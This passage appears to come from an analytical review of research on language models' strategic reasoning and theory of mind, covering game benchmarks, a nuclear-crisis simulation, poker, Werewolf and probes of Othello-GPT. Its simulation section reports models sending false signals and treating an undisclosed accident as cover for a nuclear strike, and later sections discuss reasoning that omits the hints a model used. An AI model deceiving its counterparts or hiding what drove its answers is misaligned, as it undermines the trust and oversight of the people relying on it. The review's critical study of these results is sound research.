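| GPT-4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
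| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (reasoning) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

These estimates are rough. For people in the ordinary game, for example, the range of uncertainty runs from 0 to 1.1. But the standard models' results follow the pattern one would expect from recall. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than people in the famous version and much worse when the multiplier changed. A player who remembered that 22 is a good answer would appear to reason two levels deep when the multiplier is two thirds, but only about one level deep when it is a half.

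With a multiplier of four thirds, the same reasoning leads up instead of down, from 50 to 67, 89 and then 100, so it takes fewer steps to reach the equilibrium. Yet five of the six models showed no strategic reasoning, and o1 did about as well as people. Kader and Lee think the models have trouble adapting because they have seen many examples in which the numbers go down. Their explanation is plausible, and it applies to the reasoning models as well.

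The Guessing Game is harder to solve from habit. In one example, Player 1 may choose from 100 to 900 and aims for half of Player 2's number, while Player 2 may choose from 100 to 500 and aims for one and a half times Player 1's. If Player 2 chooses at random, with an average of 300, Player 1 should pick 150. If Player 2 instead expects Player 1 to choose at random, Player 2 will want 750 but must stop at 500, so Player 1 should pick 250. The guesses go down and then up, so a player can't just keep lowering the number. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 got nearly every preliminary question about best responses wrong, and Kader and Lee left both models out. The three reasoning models did about as well as people or better, which is the strongest evidence here that reasoning training helps.

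An answer based on more steps of reasoning isn't always better, though. If ten players choose 33 and one chooses 0, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so the players who chose 33 win. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice and a player can work that out without thinking about the opponent. The estimate of 7.1 for o1 shows that o1 found this answer, which most people miss, but it doesn't show seven steps of reasoning about another mind.

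The same objection applies to *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, which estimated the reasoning depth of many models in 13 matrix games (Jia, Yuan and colleagues). o1 scored 4.7 in a competitive game and 0.1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.1 and 2.7 in the same two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who thinks even one step ahead and wants points will defect. A model that often cooperates therefore gets a depth close to zero, even if it cooperates because it prefers to. The paper also found that longer written reasoning did not consistently lead to better choices.

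### Beliefs, best responses and choices

We can't interpret a player's choice without knowing what it expected its opponent to do. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) therefore separated what a player believes about its opponent, how it evaluates its options given that belief, and what it chooses. They tested eight models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning.

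In one part of the experiment, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli told a model how many levels deep its opponent reasoned and checked whether it chose the best response. Most models could do this even for opponents that reasoned quite deeply, and reasoning models did clearly better than the others. Many errors in the beauty contest came from arithmetic and disappeared when the researchers accepted answers within 10% of the correct one instead of 5%.

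Because the beauty contest is in many textbooks, another test used a payoff table with six options per player, no story and only letters for names. Models could find best responses in this table too. One table can't show how general the ability is, but this result makes recall of a known solution an unlikely explanation.

When not told what to believe about their opponents, models usually stopped at level 3 or 4 in the beauty contest, although they could go further. They also adjusted their depth of reasoning to the opponent. In most runs, o3 played at level 2 against humans and chose the equilibrium against experts, other language models and itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning played at level 2 against humans and level 4 against language models, and chose the equilibrium against experts. Some models' answers included the argument that another language model, having learned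 from people, would reason one level deeper than people do, so the model should go deeper still.

Neither a fixed answer to the beauty contest nor a rule that always applies the equilibrium could produce these differences. The models drew a conclusion about the opponent from one or two words and chose accordingly, which is much of what inferential understanding requires. But the experiment measures whether a model's choice fits its belief about the opponent, and that belief could be wrong. The models had no real opponents to learn from, and text contains many claims about how people play this game. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also relied partly on written reasoning to identify the models' beliefs.

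Their third game has no stable stopping point. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 shekels and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is 20 again. The only equilibrium is mixed. Asking for an amount a is worth

a + 20 × (probability that the other player asks for a + 1)

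A player who asks for 20 receives 20 for certain. For 19 to be worth the same on average, the other player must ask for 20 with probability 1/20. For 18 to be worth the same, the other player must ask for 19 with probability 2/20. The same reasoning gives probabilities of 3/20 for 18, 4/20 for 17 and 5/20 for 16, and the remaining 5/20 goes to 15.

Several models chose amounts within this range, especially against experts, and mentioned the equilibrium in their reasoning. But they settled on one or two amounts instead of spreading their choices, and raising the temperature made little difference. In Kader and Lee's version of the game, people reasoned just over three steps on average, and only the reasoning version of Gemini came close. Reasoning training helps most where the steps lead to a single answer. Claude 4 Sonnet and o1 did well in the Guessing Game, but in this game they often asked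 for 20 or chose with no clear pattern.

### Judging games before playing them

Changing the rules alters a game more than changing the numbers in its payoff table. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, used 121 board games, most of them newly invented. All are variants of noughts and crosses, in which players take turns placing pieces on a grid, with different boards and rules. In some games a player gets extra moves, and in others the player who completes a row loses. The models had to estimate each game's likely outcome from its description, without playing it.

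Collins and colleagues could calculate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games. They compared the estimates with these results using R², the share of the variation in the results that the estimates account for.

| Who made the estimates | R² with perfect play |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, writing out steps | 0.38 |
| A program that simulates random moves | 0.39 |
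| o1 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.62 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |

GPT-4 did no better than a program that simulates two players moving at random, so it may have relied on general features such as the size of the board. The scores of o3 and GPT-5 are hard to explain that way. Nobody had published the outcomes of these games, and small changes in the rules can shift the advantage from one player to the other. A model that evaluates the games well has to work out what the rules imply for two players who both want to win.

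In a companion study, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a program that simulates about six games, looking only one move ahead and choosing moves to advance its own row and block the opponent's. Its estimates matched those of 238 people almost as closely as the people's answers matched one another. Playing a few rough games in their heads seems to give people enough understanding of a new game to judge it.

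Language models may be doing something similar, but the match in results doesn't show that they are. Collins and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and found some simulated play, but comparisons with familiar games and attempts at calculation were more common.

From GPT-4 to o3, OpenAI's models came closer both to the correct results under perfect play and to human estimates. GPT-5 came closer still to the correct results but moved away from the human estimates, and Collins and colleagues found it hard to make GPT-5 answer as a beginner would.

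## Evidence from crisis simulations, bluffing and tests of belief

In most of the games so far, the players had nothing to hide. In a diplomatic crisis or a hand of poker, a player can gain by making the opponent believe something false. To do this deliberately, the player has to keep track of what the opponent believes, even when it differs from what the player knows. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to represent what others believe, want or intend, and to predict their behaviour from it. Bender and her co-authors claimed in 2021 that a language model produces text without any model of the reader's mind. Games of bluff and tests of belief therefore provide the most direct behavioural evidence on that claim.

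### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis.

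The two states resemble the Cold War superpowers. State Alpha has more nuclear weapons, and State Beta has a much larger army. On each turn, both leaders choose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's cities. Each action has a value that the models don't see. All-out conventional war is worth 100, a tactical nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850 and strategic nuclear war 1,000. The side with the higher value generally gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins the game outright.

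In each turn, the model first reflects on the situation, which includes rating the opponent's honesty and its own forecasting skill. It then forecasts the opponent's next action. Finally, it chooses a public signal of what it intends to do and a private action, which may differ from the signal.

Three of the scenarios had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and four had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

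| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 8 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 6 wins, 6 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 4 wins, 8 losses |

GPT-5.2 changed the most, using nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. The strike was sensible under the rules, but like defecting in the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it took little thought about the opponent.

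The reversal rests on very few games. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, its six losses would still include all four games without a deadline about 3% of the time. The same calculation gives 3% for Claude, but this is hardly separate evidence, because half of Claude's games were against GPT-5.2.

The scenarios differed in other ways besides their deadlines. In one with a deadline, the leaders were told that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that the alternative was national annihilation and that they had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

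### How well the models predicted one another

Payne scored each forecast by how far it was from the opponent's actual move. A positive bias in the table means that a model predicted less aggressive moves than its opponents made.

| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | −6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | +43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | −55 |

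These scores are hard to interpret. The 50-point margin is generous for conventional war but strict for nuclear moves. A model that forecast artillery exchanges on the border (60 points) was counted as right if the opponent launched an all-out conventional war, but one that forecast a nuclear test explosion (250) was counted as wrong if the opponent only moved nuclear weapons forward (175). Some opponents were also much easier to predict than others. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns, and that game supplied 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts.

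Payne doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action. The models could have followed such a rule, because the prompt listed the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. As with the Prisoner's Dilemma records, a forecaster can do well by continuing a pattern and ignoring the reasons for it.

Deadlines help distinguish these two ways of forecasting, because a deadline changes what a losing player should do before that player's behaviour changes. The models made their worst forecasts near deadlines. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning and predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won. Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a massive nuclear attack. Gemini had written that its opponent's habit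 of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but it didn't account for this in its forecast. A forecaster who considered what a leader would do when facing certain defeat with almost no turns left should have given more weight to a desperate attack.

Payne also quotes the models' descriptions of one another, which he finds "remarkably perceptive" and says emerged organically. At least one description draws heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.2 wrote that Gemini's leadership profile suggested "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance". The briefing for State Alpha described the rival leader as erratic and prone to dramatic gestures, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. Similarly, when Gemini called its unpredictability a tool, it was playing a leader whose biography said he kept adversaries guessing.

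Claude's description of GPT-5.2 is better evidence. After 25 turns, Claude noted that its opponent had bluffed twice about nuclear posturing and kept doing less than it announced. The briefing didn't contain this, so Claude must have drawn it from the record of play.

The evidence about self-knowledge is weaker still. Payne had the models rate their own forecasting ability and concludes that they show credible self-awareness, but he supports this with quotations and doesn't report how well the ratings matched the models' accuracy. In one quotation, Claude writes that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation, on the same turn that it threatened its opponent's cities.

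### Whether the deception was spontaneous

According to Payne, the models "spontaneously attempt deception". In his blog post *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) explains that he designed the simulation so that models could signal one thing and do another. The format requires a signal and an action on every turn. The model must also assess how well the opponent predicts its moves, and the format lists the opponent's worst breaches under the heading "significant past deceptions". A model that fills in this form will produce text about deception and the opponent's mind, whether or not it would have raised either subject unprompted.

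The models chose whether their actions matched their signals. GPT-5.2's actions were within 50 points of its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. When Claude departed from its signal, it usually did more than it had announced, while GPT-5.2 usually did less. Nobody told them to make the two differ, so if this was deception, it was voluntary, although the simulation prompted it.

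Claude matched its signals in 84% of its low-level actions, which built trust, but exceeded them in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. Payne thinks this pattern was a cunning strategy. However, sorting the turns by how extreme the action was would produce part of the pattern even without a strategy. Suppose a player tosses one coin to choose a high or low signal and another to choose a high or low action. Its high actions would exceed its signals half the time and its low actions never would, so it would look trustworthy at low stakes and treacherous at high stakes. Sorting the turns by the signal would be a fairer test.

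It is also unclear whether a false signal could mislead anyone about the current turn. According to one appendix, opponents have to decide whether to trust a signal before they see the action. According to another, they see the signal only on the next turn, together with the action. If the second account is right, signals could affect a player's reputation but couldn't hide an attack.

In one of Payne's main examples, a late turn against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes and then chose exactly that, so it wasn't being deceptive. The simulation includes random accidents that sometimes raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, and one of these turned the campaign into strategic nuclear war.

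These accidents provide some of the best evidence of theory of mind, because only the player whose action went wrong learns that it was an accident. After one of them, Claude wrote that its opponents "don't know" the escalation was accidental, so the accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. This inference distinguishes what happened from what the opponents will think happened, and correctly identifies how to use the difference. Accidents affected 46 turns, and no model ever told its opponent about one, although they were prompted to consider it.

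Payne sees a human-like bias in how opponents mistook these accidents for deliberate aggression, but that may be too harsh. Accidents occurred in at most 15% of nuclear-level actions, and the models often deliberately went further than they had signaled, so a player who assumed that an escalation was deliberate would usually have been right.

### What the models had read

The simulation is named after Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who described conflict as a ladder of escalating steps. Another strategist, Thomas Schelling, wrote about how to make threats believable and why seeming irrational can be useful. Training text contains a great deal about both men's ideas. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that this makes the models' escalation unsurprising. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate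 in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less writing covers how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after its first strikes.

Payne answers that some historical grounding is useful because it lets the models draw on their training. He adds that the models played both states and kept their distinctive styles in either role. If Cold War texts had determined their moves, he argues, the three models should have converged on careful crisis management. The prompts did mention Kahn's ideas of rungs and escalation control, but they did not explain how to reason about thresholds or gradual responses, which the models did anyway.

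The differences between the models show that they weren't all following one script, but they could have been drawing on different parts of the same literature, which includes both advice on restraint and President Nixon's "madman theory". Learning an idea from a book doesn't rule out understanding it, since military officers also learn by reading Schelling. To show understanding, a model has to apply the idea correctly to its current opponent, and the forecasts near deadlines suggest that these models often couldn't.

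The rules also affect how much the models escalate. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a similar crisis in which the players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

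At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The more aggressive action usually gained territory, so a player who wanted to win had little reason to concede. The games had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study that compared language models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Those models were more aggressive than the experts and failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents.

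### Diplomacy, poker and Werewolf

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players lead the European powers of the early twentieth century. They negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's Cicero system reached human-level play in 2022. A separate planning component chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Cicero showed that a language model could negotiate in support of a good strategy, but because the planning component chose the moves, it did not show that a language model could work out the strategy.

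Three years later, general chat models could play the whole game without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against the same opponents. Larger models generally scored higher, though 6% to 14% of the models' orders were invalid. The two best models were o3 and Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players couldn't negotiate but by only 0.65 points when they could, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. Much of o3's advantage therefore seems to have come from choosing better orders, and its promises to other players may even have held it back.

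Poker makes it possible to calculate what a good bluff requires. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and a player bets another 100. The opponent must pay 100 to call, and will win 200 if the bet is a bluff. If a fraction b of such bets are bluffs, calling is worth

200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100

This is zero when b is one third. If the player bluffs less often than that, the opponent should fold, and the player's good hands then earn nothing extra. A player therefore has to think about all the hands the opponent might expect, not just the two cards the player holds.

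Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, found that language models played poker badly. They had 14 models play 5,000 hands each against their company's program, which plays close to a Nash equilibrium. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. GPT-4 had lost 136, about twice as many as a player would lose by folding every hand.

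In one common situation, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best starting cards and called with nearly all the others, so an observant opponent could have inferred its hand from its bets. Provost and colleagues report that the models seem to reason about one hand at a time and ignore the range of cards that either player could hold. GPT-5.3 also misread about 2% of its own hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. These misreadings explain some of its losses, but its predictable betting shows a more specific failure to consider what the opponent can infer.

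Language models may be able to play poker well. *PokerSkill* (May 2026) claims in its full title that they can play at expert level without extra training or solvers, the programs that calculate near-perfect strategies. But winning at poker would not prove theory of mind. Provost and colleagues' program plays far better than any of the models they tested, yet it doesn't adapt to individual opponents. It bluffs at the right rate because it has calculated a strategy that works against anyone.

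Adapting to a particular opponent is a better sign that a player models that opponent. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands of poker against one another. The models could see the history of up to 100 hands, including the cards their opponent had held. GPT-5.2 did best, winning 47 big blinds per 100 hands and beating every other model. The totals don't show how much of this came from learning opponents' habits and how much from generally sound play. Comparing the first ten hands of each series with the last ten would help.

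Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also ran about 31,000 games of Werewolf, in which two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves remove a villager each night, and by day everyone debates whom to expel. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rating in Werewolf but lost money at poker, where it folded too often. If a single ability to read opponents decided both games, the rankings should have been more alike, though each game also needs other skills.

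A team can also win at Werewolf without reading the other players. Under the usual rules, the Seer could announce its role at once and the Doctor could protect the Seer every night. The villagers won 73% of test games that way. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues changed the rules to block this plan, and the villagers' win rate fell to 57%.

In another Werewolf test, *WOLF* (2025), the werewolves deceived the other players in 31% of their turns. As in Payne's simulation, deception was part of the assigned role. Detecting lies is the more informative half of the test, because villagers can't learn from the rules who is lying. When a model identified a statement as a lie, it was right about 72% of the time, but the models missed about half of all lies.

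### Tests of false belief

Players can win these games for many reasons, so psychologists use a simpler test in which the answer depends on what one person believes. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The psychologist then asks a child where Sally will look when she comes back. Children under about four usually say the box, where the marble is, while older children say the basket.

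The psychologist Michal Kosinski tried such stories on language models. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new ones so that the models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) attributes to Kosinski a higher score for an older model, 93% for GPT-3.5, and compares this to a nine-year-old's performance. The two figures apparently come from different versions of the study, which is a reason not to take a model's "mental age" literally.

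A new story can still pose a familiar problem, just as new payoffs can. Tomer Ullman tested for this in 2023 by changing small details of standard stories so that the correct answer was reversed. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered as if she believed the label, much as it had kept defecting in the Prisoner's Delight.

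Ullman concluded that these models probably lacked theory of mind. That conclusion was reasonable for GPT-3.5 but doesn't settle the question for its successors.

In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues made a much larger comparison, with about 1,900 people and tests that also covered irony, hints and social blunders. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and hints, but worse at recognising when a speaker had unknowingly said something hurtful. It did well when asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know. GPT-4 could evidently make the inference but tended not to commit to it, so this is another failure that understates competence.

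Among the 41 open models that *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested, larger ones also tended to be more sensitive to what a character knows, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). But the patterns the models had learned from text did not fully account for people's answers. People may therefore use more than the statistics of language when they reason about beliefs, or they may use those statistics better than these models do.

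GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models now, and researchers have turned to harder tests. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses Schelling points, which are choices people can converge on without communicating because each expects the others to find them obvious. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tests models by what they do instead of by their answers to questions about a story, and it reports specific weaknesses in how they represent their own mental states. Both make it harder for a model to succeed by recognising a familiar plot.

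Even a model that passes every false-belief test may not be using a concept of belief. Suppose someone photographs the marble in the basket before Anne moves it. The photograph and Sally's belief are then both out of date, but the photograph has no mind. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found that two open models handle beliefs with general mechanisms, in which some components detect when any representation differs from the current state of the world and others then retrieve the answer. They leave open whether the models also process beliefs in some special way.

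This result counts against the idea that the models just repeat answers to famous stories, and also against crediting them with a special faculty for understanding minds. A general method is enough to predict where Sally will look, because everyone knows she wants her marble. To predict what a losing leader will do on the last turn, a model also has to work out what the leader wants and how much he will risk to get it.

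## What written reasoning and internal states show

A model's game moves, forecasts and answers to questions about stories don't show how it arrived at them, but its written reasoning may help explain this. Researchers who have the model's parameters can also record the numbers it computes as it produces each token, or change those numbers and see how the output changes.

### Reasons and moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma

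Much of Payne and Alloui-Cros's case that their models reasoned rests on the explanations the models wrote before each move. Two language models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, classified a random tenth of these explanations, about 3,200 in all. They recorded whether each explanation mentioned how long the match might last and whether it contained a model of the opponent.

Payne and Alloui-Cros give the agreement between the two classifiers as 0.79, but their detailed results give 0.75 for match length and only 0.60 for opponents. The measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for lucky agreement. Google's model found a model of the opponent in 73% of explanations and Anthropic's in 85.5%. If both had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on

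0.73 × 0.855 + 0.27 × 0.145 ≈ 66.3%

of the explanations. They actually agreed on 86.6%, so kappa is (86.6 − 66.3) / (100 − 66.3), or about 0.60.

Google's classifier required an explicit guess about the opponent's strategy, while Anthropic's accepted any reaction to past moves, such as "they cooperated, so I will too". A player that only copies its opponent's last move would meet Anthropic's standard.

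Payne and Alloui-Cros found that the models' explanations and moves were correlated. After an opponent had defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when they modelled the opponent in their explanation and never when they didn't, although there were only about 23 cases of the latter. They conclude that the explanation is the decision-making process "made visible".

A shared cause could also explain the link between what a model writes and how it plays. If an opponent has defected five times in a row, a model is more likely to write about the opponent and more likely to defect, whether or not the words affect the move. In the tournament that repeatedly reintroduced a Random player, Gemini cooperated in 93% of sampled moves when it mentioned the match length and in 14% when it didn't. Hostile opponents probably led Gemini both to defect and to write about them instead of the match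 length.

The explanation comes before the move, so it can affect the move. But the network may already strongly favour one letter before it starts writing, and then write an explanation to fit that choice.

The models' mistakes are better evidence. In one sampled move of the 75% tournament, Gemini cooperated after writing that the match would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure is 1.33. In another match, just after its opponent defected, an OpenAI model wrongly wrote that both players had always cooperated, and then it cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model that had already chosen from the real history would have defected. That is plausible, but an existing lean towards cooperation could also have produced the false statement. An experimenter could test this by correcting Gemini's figure to 1.33 and having it choose again from the corrected text.

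### Editing the reasoning and planting hints

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues made similar edits to Claude models' reasoning on other tasks, cutting it short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. If a serious mistake in one step doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. Results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so we can't use tests on arithmetic to determine whether a model's reasons for defecting are genuine.

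Researchers can also remove the reasoning altogether. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had open models play 50-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves. Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round when it had to name a move immediately, but defected in nearly every round when it first reasoned step by step. Two Qwen models also shifted towards defection, but less consistently. When the models reasoned in a private scratchpad instead, their play varied greatly from run to run.

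The written steps therefore changed the moves. But an experiment that adds or removes the whole text can't show that the reasons in it caused the change. The prompt also named mutual defection as the equilibrium, and the extra steps may simply have given that statement more influence.

Another test is to plant a hint. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a line suggesting that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Chen and colleagues ran this test on reasoning models in 2025 and found that the models rarely mentioned the hints they used.

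Whether a model mentions a hint can depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so a hidden cue would be hardest to spot when the model gets the answer right. *Lie to Me* also cites work that found three reasoning models considerably more faithful than ordinary models, but that work tested only hints that encourage a model to agree with the user.

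A game prompt contains many possible cues, including the letters C and D, the standard payoffs and any description of the opponent. A cue may affect a move even if the explanation of the move doesn't mention it. So Gemini may have taken its opponents into account in the 75% tournament, even though most of its explanations there contained no model of the opponent.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* also describes a 2026 experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal states whether it would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted this as well as a language model that read all the reasoning afterwards. The internal states therefore already contained information about what the model would do, though a model's initial leaning can still change.

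### Reading a board from a list of moves

The best-known experiment with probes uses Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board. To place a disc, a player must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

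Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello. Each game was a list of random legal moves, written as squares such as "C4". The network never received the rules, the colours of the discs or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. The network also succeeded when a quarter of the game tree was missing from its training data, which is the example Yetman uses, and this rules out simple memorising.

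Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network. They worked as follows:

1. They ran the network on the opening moves of a game and recorded the 512 numbers that one of its eight layers computed at the last move.
2. They paired these numbers with the true state of each square: black, white or empty.
3. They trained a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the squares from the numbers, and left the network itself unchanged.
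4. They tested the probe on examples that it had not seen.

At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, or about one per board. The same kind of probe misclassified at least 25% on an untrained network, so training made the state of the board much easier to find.

Still, probe results can be misleading. The list of moves determines the board position, so a powerful probe might work out some of the position itself rather than read it from the network. The network might also contain information about the board without using it.

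To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited it. For example, if square E6 held a white disc, they adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe classified the disc as black. They then let the remaining layers finish the calculation and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board before the edit and 0.12 after it. Even on boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Recalled games can't explain that result, because no game in the training data reached those boards.

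*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares finding the board inside the model to hearing something call out legal moves for your Othello game, then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. Editing the model's board corresponds to swapping one seed and hearing the calls change.

Li and colleagues needed a probe with an extra layer because linear probes, which only take weighted sums, misclassified more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the labels caused these errors. The network tracks discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than as black or white. A black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, so no fixed weighted sum can turn one description into the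 other. With the new labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

This strengthens the case, because weighted sums are too simple to work out which discs have flipped. It also made the stored board easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding one fixed set of numbers at each layer. The edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's warning that a network's categories may not match human ones applies here too, since researchers who had looked only for black and white discs would have underestimated how simply the network stores the board.

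Networks trained on other formal material give similar results. Li and colleagues built on a 2021 study by Toshniwal and colleagues, whose language model learned chess from move lists and seemed to track the board. In 2023, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a language model on small programs and found that a probe could partly recover the states those programs pass through when they run. Their result is relevant to Bender and Koller's claim about source code, but the model did not learn from code alone, because each training program came with examples of its inputs and outputs.

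### One board or many local rules

Othello-GPT has to work out the board mostly in parallel, and it seems to do so with many small rules. Nanda and colleagues note that its eight layers give it too few steps to update the board after each move of a 60-move game, as a person could.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which Lin and colleagues had found a year earlier. When A4 is the latest move and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron, or unit of the network, marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". To look for more rules, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one layer, these questions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

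The researchers then switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 a legal move. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with only 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. So these neurons do affect the output, but in most positions something else kept the move available.

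Othello-GPT may have learned many separate cases of trapping discs without learning the general idea. Someone who grasps the idea can play on a ten-by-ten board, and nothing suggests that this network could. But the local rules don't rule out a representation of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as a mapping that ideally preserves the structure of the world, and a patchwork of rules can produce such a mapping. The edits show that later layers use it.

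However, Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its whole internal board became correct. Most empty squares may be legal moves by that stage, so a shortcut could work. Yet when they edited the network's internal board in late positions, its predictions still changed as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors.

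### Good directions from an impossible map

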